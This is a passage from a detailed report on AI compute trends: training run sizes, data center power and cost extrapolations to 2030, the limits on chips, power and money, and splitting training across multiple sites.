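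Training runs also grew longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounts for the rest of the growth in training compute. Multiplied by the factor of 3.4, this gives total growth of 4.8 times a year, within the usual range of 4 to 5.

Grok 4's training run seems to have used a much larger share of its machine than earlier runs did. Epoch AI assumes it ran on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so its 246 million H100-hours would have taken 102 days. At 40 percent utilization, the run needed a machine with a peak of about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus 1 had a peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. The largest machine, now Colossus 2, is again at least ten times as fast as the run required.

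In late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times as many as Grok 4 used. This assumes that runs don't get longer. If they kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, about 1.3 million would be enough, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

### Experiments and other uses

Developers use most of the research computing they pay for for work other than training the models they release. They test ideas on small models, generate artificial training text, and train models they then abandon. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

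| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between \$5 million and \$51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

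These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

Machines can be much bigger than any one training run needs, in large part because developers also use them for experiments. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Each experiment needs only a fraction of a site's chips, so developers can run many at once.

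### Reinforcement learning and the smaller GPT-5

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then turns the model into a useful product. This stage increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make post-training much more productive, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The estimate is rough because it relies on little data and the reduction varies between tests.

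This is the most likely reason why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published either figure, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less. OpenAI could in principle have gained even more by applying the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments, chip time and good training tasks. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming.

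Until GPT-5, each GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a run of that size would have occupied all of Colossus 1 for about 145 days.

OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to nearly double in 2025, to about \$9 billion, so the smaller final run didn't mean that the company was using less computing overall.

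The saving is also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then require as much compute as making the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet.

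Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations. They actually performed far fewer, because generating the attempts uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Across both ranges, Beam's reinforcement learning would have used between a fifth of and almost four times the compute of its pre-training, which is far above the old 1 percent even at the low end.

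### The longest run worth doing

A developer can also do more computation on the same machine by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 models that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. But a very long run will produce a worse model than a competitor's run that starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes on the same day.

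Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and buys all the chips when the run starts. Starting L years before the deadline gives more time, but each dollar then buys less computing. If the computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year, the total is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when the run length L equals 1/g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so the best run is shorter when technology improves faster. If several kinds of progress contribute, g is the sum of their rates.

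| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |
| Chips and algorithms, with newer growth rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. If a developer can add chips during the run, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because in the model the developer has to keep the training method chosen at the start.

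The 8.6-month result is Epoch AI's own update, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, which means that algorithms need a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. Progress in algorithms is the main uncertainty. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year, the longest run worth doing would be 12 months, and at a factor of 6 it would be less than 6 months. With Epoch AI's newer estimate for chips, a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, the 8.6 months would shorten only to 8.

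If runs keep lengthening at the same pace, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow only about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers made up the difference with larger machines. An 8.6-month run on all of Colossus 2 would use 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 8-bit precision.

Several things could make the best run shorter than the model suggests. Hardware failures and bugs do more damage in long runs, and uncertainty about future technology makes it risky to commit a machine for most of a year. Developers that rent chips can also wait and then use more of them for a shorter time. On the other hand, the choice of method is less final than the model assumes, because developers can apply a new post-training method to an existing AI model without repeating the pre-training.

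### Why utilization falls as runs grow

Adding chips to a training run makes each of them less productive, because they spend more time exchanging data and waiting. One common way to divide the work is to give each group of chips some of the model's layers and pass the data along like an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first pieces of data arrive, and the first group has to wait for results to come back. The idle share of the time is

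(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

where "pieces" is the number of parts into which the developer cuts each batch of text. With 4 stages and 12 pieces, the chips are idle 20 percent of the time. With 60 pieces, the share falls to about 5 percent.

But smaller pieces cause a different delay. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiply-adds in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so it has to use each number many times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Square matrices need about 900 rows and columns for this. If the developer cuts the work into smaller matrices, the circuits sit idle while the chip reads from memory.

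Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, combined these effects in a mathematical model. They calculated the most efficient way to divide a three-month run among H100s and similar chips, and found three thresholds:

- Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, utilization starts to fall significantly.
- With the fastest specialized links between servers, this point moves to about 10³⁰ FLOP.
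- Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the run is impossible even at low utilization.

The last threshold comes from delays that extra chips can't remove. Each layer needs the result of the layer before it, and each training step needs the corrections from the previous one. Signals take time to travel between chips, so only a limited number of steps fit into three months.

Developers could do more work in each step by using larger batches of text, but once a batch is large enough to show clearly how the parameters should change, more text adds little. By one argument in the paper, the useful batch size grows with only the sixth root of training compute, so a run with ten times the compute could use batches only about 1.5 times as large. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, if they learned as well as today's deeper ones.

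A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would be almost exactly at the first threshold. Its utilization might not fall there, because NVIDIA's GB200 servers connect 72 GPUs through their fastest links, compared with 8 in the H100 servers. But the model also makes optimistic assumptions, such as a perfectly even division of work between chips, so utilization could start falling earlier in practice.

Recent measurements of utilization are below the 40 percent used in the examples above. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 608 training jobs that a research group ran on H100s in late summer 2025, each using between 8 and 5,888 chips. Utilization averaged 25 percent and varied widely between jobs. Many of these jobs were probably less carefully tuned than a frontier run.

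*BaGuaLu-2* (2026) tested software for training large models efficiently on many chips. Utilization averaged 33 percent across tests with 128 to 12,288 GPUs, and the developers report no loss of performance at the largest size. This result is encouraging for runs with about ten thousand chips, but Colossus 2 has almost fifty times as many. At 25 percent utilization, its 100-day run would total about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 8 bits, still 12 times the estimate for Grok 4.

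## Where do the trends lead by 2030, and what could stop them?

If the growth of 2019 to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost \$200 billion in hardware. In mid-2026 Colossus 2 was about a year ahead of that trend, and sites under construction could keep the largest system on trend until 2028. After that, supplying many gigawatts to one site and earning enough revenue to pay for the machines will probably be harder than getting the chips.

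### The extrapolation from 2025

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus 1 in March 2025 and applied the yearly growth rates of the top ten machines:

| June of | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | AI chips | Facility power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | \$14 billion |
| 2027 | 1 × 10²¹ | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | \$25 billion |
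| 2028 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | \$50 billion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | \$100 billion |
| 2030 | 2 × 10²² | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | \$200 billion |

These values are slightly lower than the growth rates imply. They fit 12 months of growth between March 2025 and June 2026, which are 15 months apart. Including the missing three months would raise the 2030 values to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP/s, 2.4 million chips and 10 gigawatts, while the cost would still round to \$200 billion.

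The uncertainty in the growth rates matters much more, because it compounds over five years. The next table shows five-year projections from Colossus 1 using the 90 percent interval for each rate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Value in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.35–2.74× | 1.8–3.9 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Chips | 1.45–1.78× | 1.4–4.1 million |
| Facility power | 1.6–2.2× | 3.5–19 GW |
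| Hardware cost | 1.8–2.1× | \$150–340 billion |

The power estimate therefore ranges from about twice the power of today's largest site to the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. Even these ranges depend on the old trends continuing.

### The forecast for 2026

The June 2026 forecast counts H100-equivalents at 16 bits and Epoch AI counts them at 8 bits, but the two counts are about the same for Colossus 2. The forecast also uses facility power, so Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of IT power must be multiplied by a PUE for comparison. The range below uses PUEs from 1.10, which Pilz and colleagues assumed, to 1.4, Epoch AI's peak value.

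| | Forecast for June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 440,000 |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1 GW | 1.0–1.3 GW |
| Hardware cost | \$14 billion | \$25 billion | about \$25 billion |

Colossus 2 was close to the 2027 forecast on every measure, but it arrived a year early. The trend correctly predicted the proportions between chips, power and cost.

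That lead depends on one site, Colossus 2. Without it, the largest site in June 2026 would have been New Carlisle, with 686,000 H100-equivalents. Fifteen months of growth at the old rate would have given about 640,000, so the rest of the industry was close to the trend.

### The sites planned for 2028

In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked data centers by the IT power they should have when complete. It included planned sites only if construction had started and the project had a good chance of being finished. The facility power values below use Epoch AI's default peak PUEs.

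| Site | IT power when complete | Facility power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | 2027 |

All five would reach the 2 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for June 2028. At \$26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the hardware for each would cost \$40 billion to \$59 billion, close to the extrapolated \$50 billion.

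Computing performance is less certain because it depends on chips that are not yet installed. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, above the extrapolated 3 million. With 1,632 megawatts of IT power, Hyperion would then have about 2,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, almost twice the ratio at Colossus 2. If Meta used chips no more efficient than those at Colossus 2, Hyperion would have only about 1.9 million. New Carlisle is projected to have more power than Hyperion but only 1.7 million H100-equivalents in March 2028, because it would have fewer per megawatt.

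Epoch AI forecast in June that the record would not rise again until the second half of 2027. No other site has passed Colossus 2 so far, but Colossus 2 itself has grown by a third since the forecast. The first site projected to rival it is Google's Goodnight site in Texas, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. By then Colossus 2 could have about 1.8 million, if it reaches its planned power with equally efficient chips. A clear new record would therefore have to wait for QTS's Cedar Rapids campus, projected to have 3.5 million in November 2027, or for Hyperion.

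### How well have completion dates held up?

Epoch AI's projections from June 2026 can already be compared with its estimates from late November:

| Site | Projection from June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million on 1 July | 1.1 million by mid-June |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 on 31 October | 293,000 at the end of October |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 1.0 million on 1 November |
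| New Carlisle | 820,000 on 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | 770,000 by 30 November |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 on 15 November | below 769,000 in late November |

The value for Cedar Rapids follows from its absence from Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites. Half of these projections held and the other half were too optimistic, although the date for Abilene is inferred from the pace of construction. If Hyperion were as late as New Carlisle, it would reach its projected size around the start of May 2028.

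Forecasts from November 2025 show a similar pattern over a longer period. *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, correctly named Colossus 2 as the largest site of 2026 and put it at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 5 percent below the November 2026 estimate. It also forecast 5 million each for Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin by late 2027 or early 2028. Seven months later, Epoch AI had cut Hyperion's figure by a quarter. It has also lowered its estimate of Fairwater's final power from 3.3 gigawatts to about 2.7, and now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028.

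Construction itself is fast. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt site can take two years or less to build, measured from the first visible land clearing to the earliest date when facility power reaches a gigawatt. Both dates are approximate, because permits and sharp satellite images appear only at intervals. Colossus 2 was faster, passing a gigawatt of facility power less than 16 months after Epoch AI's first entry for the site, which dates from the end of February 2025 and shows nothing running.

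At that pace, a company could start building a site in 2028 and open it in 2030, so the lack of a 9-gigawatt site in today's rankings is weak evidence against the extrapolation. But power plants can take longer to build than the data centers they supply, so the company might have to secure its electricity before construction starts.

### Two studies of what is feasible by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, asked how large a training run the world could support by the end of the decade. It estimated the limits separately:

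| Limit | Supply available for one run | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays between calculation steps | no fixed supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

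The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. The machine that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for 2030 could complete such a run in about 145 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

The study's power estimate for that run starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including all overheads, they needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much computation, but Sevilla and colleagues assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit training would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

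EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity research institute EPRI wrote with Epoch AI, made a similar calculation from growth rates:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The study assumed that compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, efficiency by 1.33 to 1.52, and run length by 1.10 to 1.20. Power would then grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 a year, faster than the factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025, mainly because the study expected run lengths to grow more slowly than before. The largest runs drew 100–150 megawatts in 2025, and the study expected them to need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI puts the 2030 range at 4–16 gigawatts.

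Some of these assumptions already look too cautious. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that North American AI data centers totaled 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and expected that total to grow about 47 percent a year, reaching 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The 99 sites in its database now have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. Some of those sites are outside North America, but the database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the North American total is probably well above 9.5 gigawatts.

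EPRI forecast that American AI capacity would grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 by 2030, but its 2025 figure was probably too low as well. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025. Even at the efficiency of Colossus 2, which older chips can't match, they would need almost 13 gigawatts of IT power.

Colossus 2 could now perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, which is also the lower end of the 2024 estimate for a single campus. A site large enough for the training run EPRI projected for 2028 therefore exists two years early, but no developer has disclosed a run of that size.

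### Chips

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the two million chips in the largest machine of 2030 would be between 1 and 27 percent of a year's world production. They start from an estimated 2 million to 4.5 million AI chips made in 2024 and apply a growth rate of 1.3 to 2 times a year from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Five years of growth gives between 7.4 million and 144 million chips a year.

Newer data narrow this range, although production in 2026 has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes earlier Epoch AI data, gives an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Applying both rates to 2026:

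- At 2.6 times a year, the total reaches 52.5 million, so buyers receive about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026.
- At 3.3 times a year, the total reaches 66.7 million, so they receive about 46 million.

A GPU at Colossus 2 equals about 2.5 H100s, so this output equals 13–19 million Colossus 2 GPUs. If production then grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year, it reaches between 37 million and 300 million chips in 2030. Two million chips would be 0.7 to 5 percent of that. The true number of chips is probably higher and the share lower, because many AI chips are slower than those at Colossus 2.

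Colossus 2 has only 3 to 5 percent as many H100-equivalents as chip makers are likely to deliver this year, so the largest machine alone is unlikely to run into a worldwide chip shortage.

Production could still fall short of total demand. The 2024 study identified two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Growth may have slowed in the past year because of such limits, or because buyers lacked buildings and power for more chips. Even so, the study's central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run in 2030 remains plausible. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 900 million by the end of 2029, and one developer would need about a ninth of it.

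### Money and the revenue it requires

The extrapolated machine would need \$200 billion of hardware, and buildings and cooling would add \$90 billion at the \$10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume. They considered this compatible with companies' plans in 2025, when Microsoft intended to spend \$80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon more than \$100 billion. Amazon plans \$220 billion of capital spending for 2026, so a company of that size could build the machine over two or three years if it made the project a priority.

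Whether the machine would pay for itself is a separate matter. Epoch AI's yearly cost factors, 0.24 for hardware and 0.13 for buildings, allow a rough estimate:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | \$200 billion × 0.24 | \$48 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | \$90 billion × 0.13 | \$12 billion |
| Electricity and other operations | about \$0.9 billion per GW of IT power | \$6–7 billion |
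| Total | | about \$66 billion |

This total includes a normal return for lenders and shareholders. It is about 40 percent more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, and a developer also has to pay for staff, other data centers and serving its users. A developer that could spend a quarter of its revenue on its largest site would need revenue of about \$260 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, which makes that figure less implausible than it would have seemed in 2024.

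Growth in the industry's total spending will almost certainly slow before 2030, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about \$670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's narrower measure, which covers investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks, rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP by the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending at the large cloud companies has grown by about 70 percent a year. Four more years at that rate would take the \$670 billion to \$5.6 trillion, about 17 percent of today's GDP.

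Even slower growth would require enormous revenue. Quartz (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that companies need to invest \$5.2 trillion in data centers by 2030. If two thirds of that went to hardware, as in Epoch AI's cost model, capital costs alone would be about \$1.1 trillion a year.

The largest machine could keep growing for a while after total spending slowed, if companies put a larger share of their money into one site. But if developers stopped increasing their budgets, growth would depend on cheaper computing. By Epoch AI's latest figure, chip performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, doubling every 21 months, while training compute now doubles about every five months. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. On that view, another increase as large as the one in the six years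 after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

Whether investors keep paying depends on what the larger models can do. EPRI noted that beyond some point, better performance and higher revenue might not justify the cost of scaling. It saw little evidence of a plateau in 2025, but pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained models with about a tenth of the compute of comparable American ones. Such savings could reduce the need for large machines, or make larger ones more attractive because each operation would achieve more.

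### Power

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint. They think a 2-gigawatt machine is feasible in 2028, but expect a 9-gigawatt one in 2030 to face severe problems with permits and equipment, and possibly local opposition. No single industrial site was known to need several gigawatts when they wrote.

The power needs of a 9-gigawatt site support their view. It would need more electricity than the largest American power plant, the 6.8-gigawatt Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. In 2024, the nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center region, had about 5 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that OpenAI's Stargate program in the United States will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but that total is spread over seven sites.

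Grid operators are also short of capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expects to have too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025. Goldman Sachs warned that year that the shortage could severely limit the AI industry's growth (Fortune, 2025).

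Epoch AI has since been more optimistic. In November 2025 it estimated that American AI data centers would need 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027, and called the upper figure, about 5 percent of average American generation, large but manageable. Developers also don't have to wait for the grid:

- They can build their own gas plants. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, count 75 gigawatts of binding orders in the supply chain for on-site power.
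- They can agree to cut their load at times of peak demand, about 1 to 5 percent of the time, in exchange for power that a utility could not otherwise offer.

Developers can also afford expensive electricity, because electricity makes up only about 7 percent of a site's yearly cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the equipment to power a training run in 2030 to cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs. A company that has already decided to buy the GPUs might well pay that much to use them sooner.

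Both solutions have limits. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* cites an advisory board to the US energy secretary, which found that flexible demand can relieve the grid but doesn't remove the need for reliable new generation. Turbine orders also take time to fill, and a very large site would need many turbines. SpaceXAI has about 2.5 gigawatts of turbines for Colossus 2, or 1.4 times the site's facility power. At that ratio, a 9-gigawatt site without a grid connection would need about 13 gigawatts of turbines, a sixth of all the orders that Holbrook and colleagues count.

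So far, power has not slowed the largest sites. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, while Pilz and colleagues had found a factor of 2.0 for facility power up to March 2025. Colossus 2 shows why older forecasts were too pessimistic. According to the 2024 study, no power station then planned was likely to supply more than 3 gigawatts to a data center beside it by 2030, since recent plants of that size had taken about five years to build. SpaceXAI came close to that figure at Colossus 2 within two years by installing dozens of small turbines.

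Known plans suggest that growth in the largest system's power will slow to about 1.5 times a year, from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts of IT power to the 2,263 megawatts planned at Fairwater Wisconsin in the second quarter of 2028. After that, the record would have to more than triple in about two years to reach 9 gigawatts of facility power by June 2030. Larger plans may exist, because Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction hasn't begun.

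The United States can probably supply enough power for the AI industry's total growth if companies pay for new plants. Supplying 9 gigawatts at one site by 2030 is much harder, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that only 2 to 5 gigawatts per campus would be feasible by then. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took a similar view of 5-gigawatt sites, with new power capacity as the main technical barrier and on-site generation as the most practical way around it. A developer that can't get enough power at one campus can also try to split its training runs between several.

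Power is mainly an American constraint. Thirty gigawatts would be only about 2.5 percent of China's generation. Fortune reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma, after touring China's AI hubs, wrote on X that people there consider energy a "solved problem". China's developers are short of advanced chips instead. The same 30 gigawatts would take half of France's generation and 90 percent of Britain's.

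### Cancelled projects and local opposition

Announced plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI reached its 2029 target for American capacity years early, after contracting for 3 gigawatts in 90 days. But the target counts contracted capacity, and Stargate had only about 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026. OpenAI also rejected an expansion at Abilene, paused a British project because of high energy costs, and abandoned a site in Norway.

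A cancellation by one company doesn't always reduce the total. Epoch AI's June data list Microsoft as the owner and user of the Abilene expansion, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents projected for November 2027. Similarly, Goodnight's developer, Crusoe, cut its plan in 2025 from seven buildings to as few as three or four, but Epoch AI now expects Goodnight to be the first site to pass Colossus 2.

Local opposition can stop a project more permanently. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. Opponents of data center moratoria have challenged them in court as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review*.

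A ban in one town mostly moves construction elsewhere, because distance from users matters little for AI. A signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. A statewide pause would be more serious in a state with cheap gas and many large sites. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, including Abilene and Goodnight, and more than twice as many as any other state.

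## Can one training run be spread over several sites?

Developers can split a training run between sites, and Google and OpenAI reportedly already have. Ordinary training would lose only a few percent of its speed over dedicated fiber, even with sites a thousand kilometers apart. Methods that rarely exchange data can use much slower links, but the controlled tests of their quality cover models far smaller than frontier models.

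### Why training runs usually stay on one campus

The chips combine their corrections to the model after every training step, so a run spread over several sites has to send them between sites each time.

When developers split a single layer of the model over several chips, those chips exchange data many times within each training step, so they have to be close together. In a run over two sites, each site would therefore hold a complete copy of the model and process its own share of the text. This method, called data parallelism, requires only one exchange between the sites per step.

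Distance itself adds little delay to that exchange. Signals in optical fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A signal between them therefore needs at least 6 milliseconds each way, while a step in a very large run may take several seconds.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion corrections per step. At 16 bits each, they come to 16 terabits, or two terabytes. The table shows how long it would take to send them from one site to another. It uses a step of five seconds, about the length in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which is also the source of the data rates.

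| Link | Data rate per second | Time to send 16 terabits | Compared with a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 320 times as long |
| One network port of an AI server | 400 gigabits | 40 seconds | 8 times as long |
| One pair of optical fibers | 51.2 terabits | 0.31 seconds | 6% |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 terabits | 0.08 seconds | 1.6% |

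The fiber pair in the table carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. Exchanging corrections over it would make each step 6 percent longer if the chips did nothing while they waited. The percentage is higher for shorter steps, at 31 percent for a one-second step. In practice, the chips can send the corrections for some layers while still calculating those for others, which avoids part of the delay.

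The cable between the sites is the bottleneck, because the servers can send data much faster than the cable can carry it. Epoch AI calculates that the servers at a 300-megawatt site have network ports with a combined capacity of about 44 petabits (44,000 terabits) per second.

### A 10-gigawatt run over dedicated fiber

One way to spread a run over several sites is to lay enough fiber between them to train in the ordinary way. In October 2025, Epoch AI sketched a plan for a 10-gigawatt run, about the size expected in 2030 if the trend in the largest machines continues. The plan connects 23 sites in the eastern United States with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

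The sites would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as the largest model whose training details it knew. As a worst case, it assumed that the whole run was pre-training, which is harder to split between sites than reinforcement learning. The delay follows from these steps:

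- The model reads 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes 1.8 million steps.
- To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
- The corrections for 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits per second, sending them takes 0.19 seconds.
- The signal's trip around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds per step.

This delay is less than 5 percent of the step, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus. The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. If useful batches were half as large, the steps would be half as long and the delay would be about 9 percent of each step.

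Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost \$410 million, with \$290 million for laying fiber and \$120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about \$90 billion and the servers \$150 billion. The network estimate appears to leave out the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At 800 gigabits per channel, each connection needs 7,500 channels, each with a transceiver at both ends, or about 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring. If each cost \$5,000, they would add \$1.7 billion. The network would then cost five times the published estimate, but still less than 1 percent as much as the buildings and servers.

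The plan's power supply is less certain. The spare capacity at the 23 plants adds up to almost exactly 10 gigawatts, which leaves no margin, and Epoch AI thinks these particular plants probably couldn't provide that much. It uses them to show that enough power exists within a few thousand kilometers.

### Exchanging data less often

The other solution is to let each site train on its own for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

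1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites compare their parameters with the starting values and average the changes.
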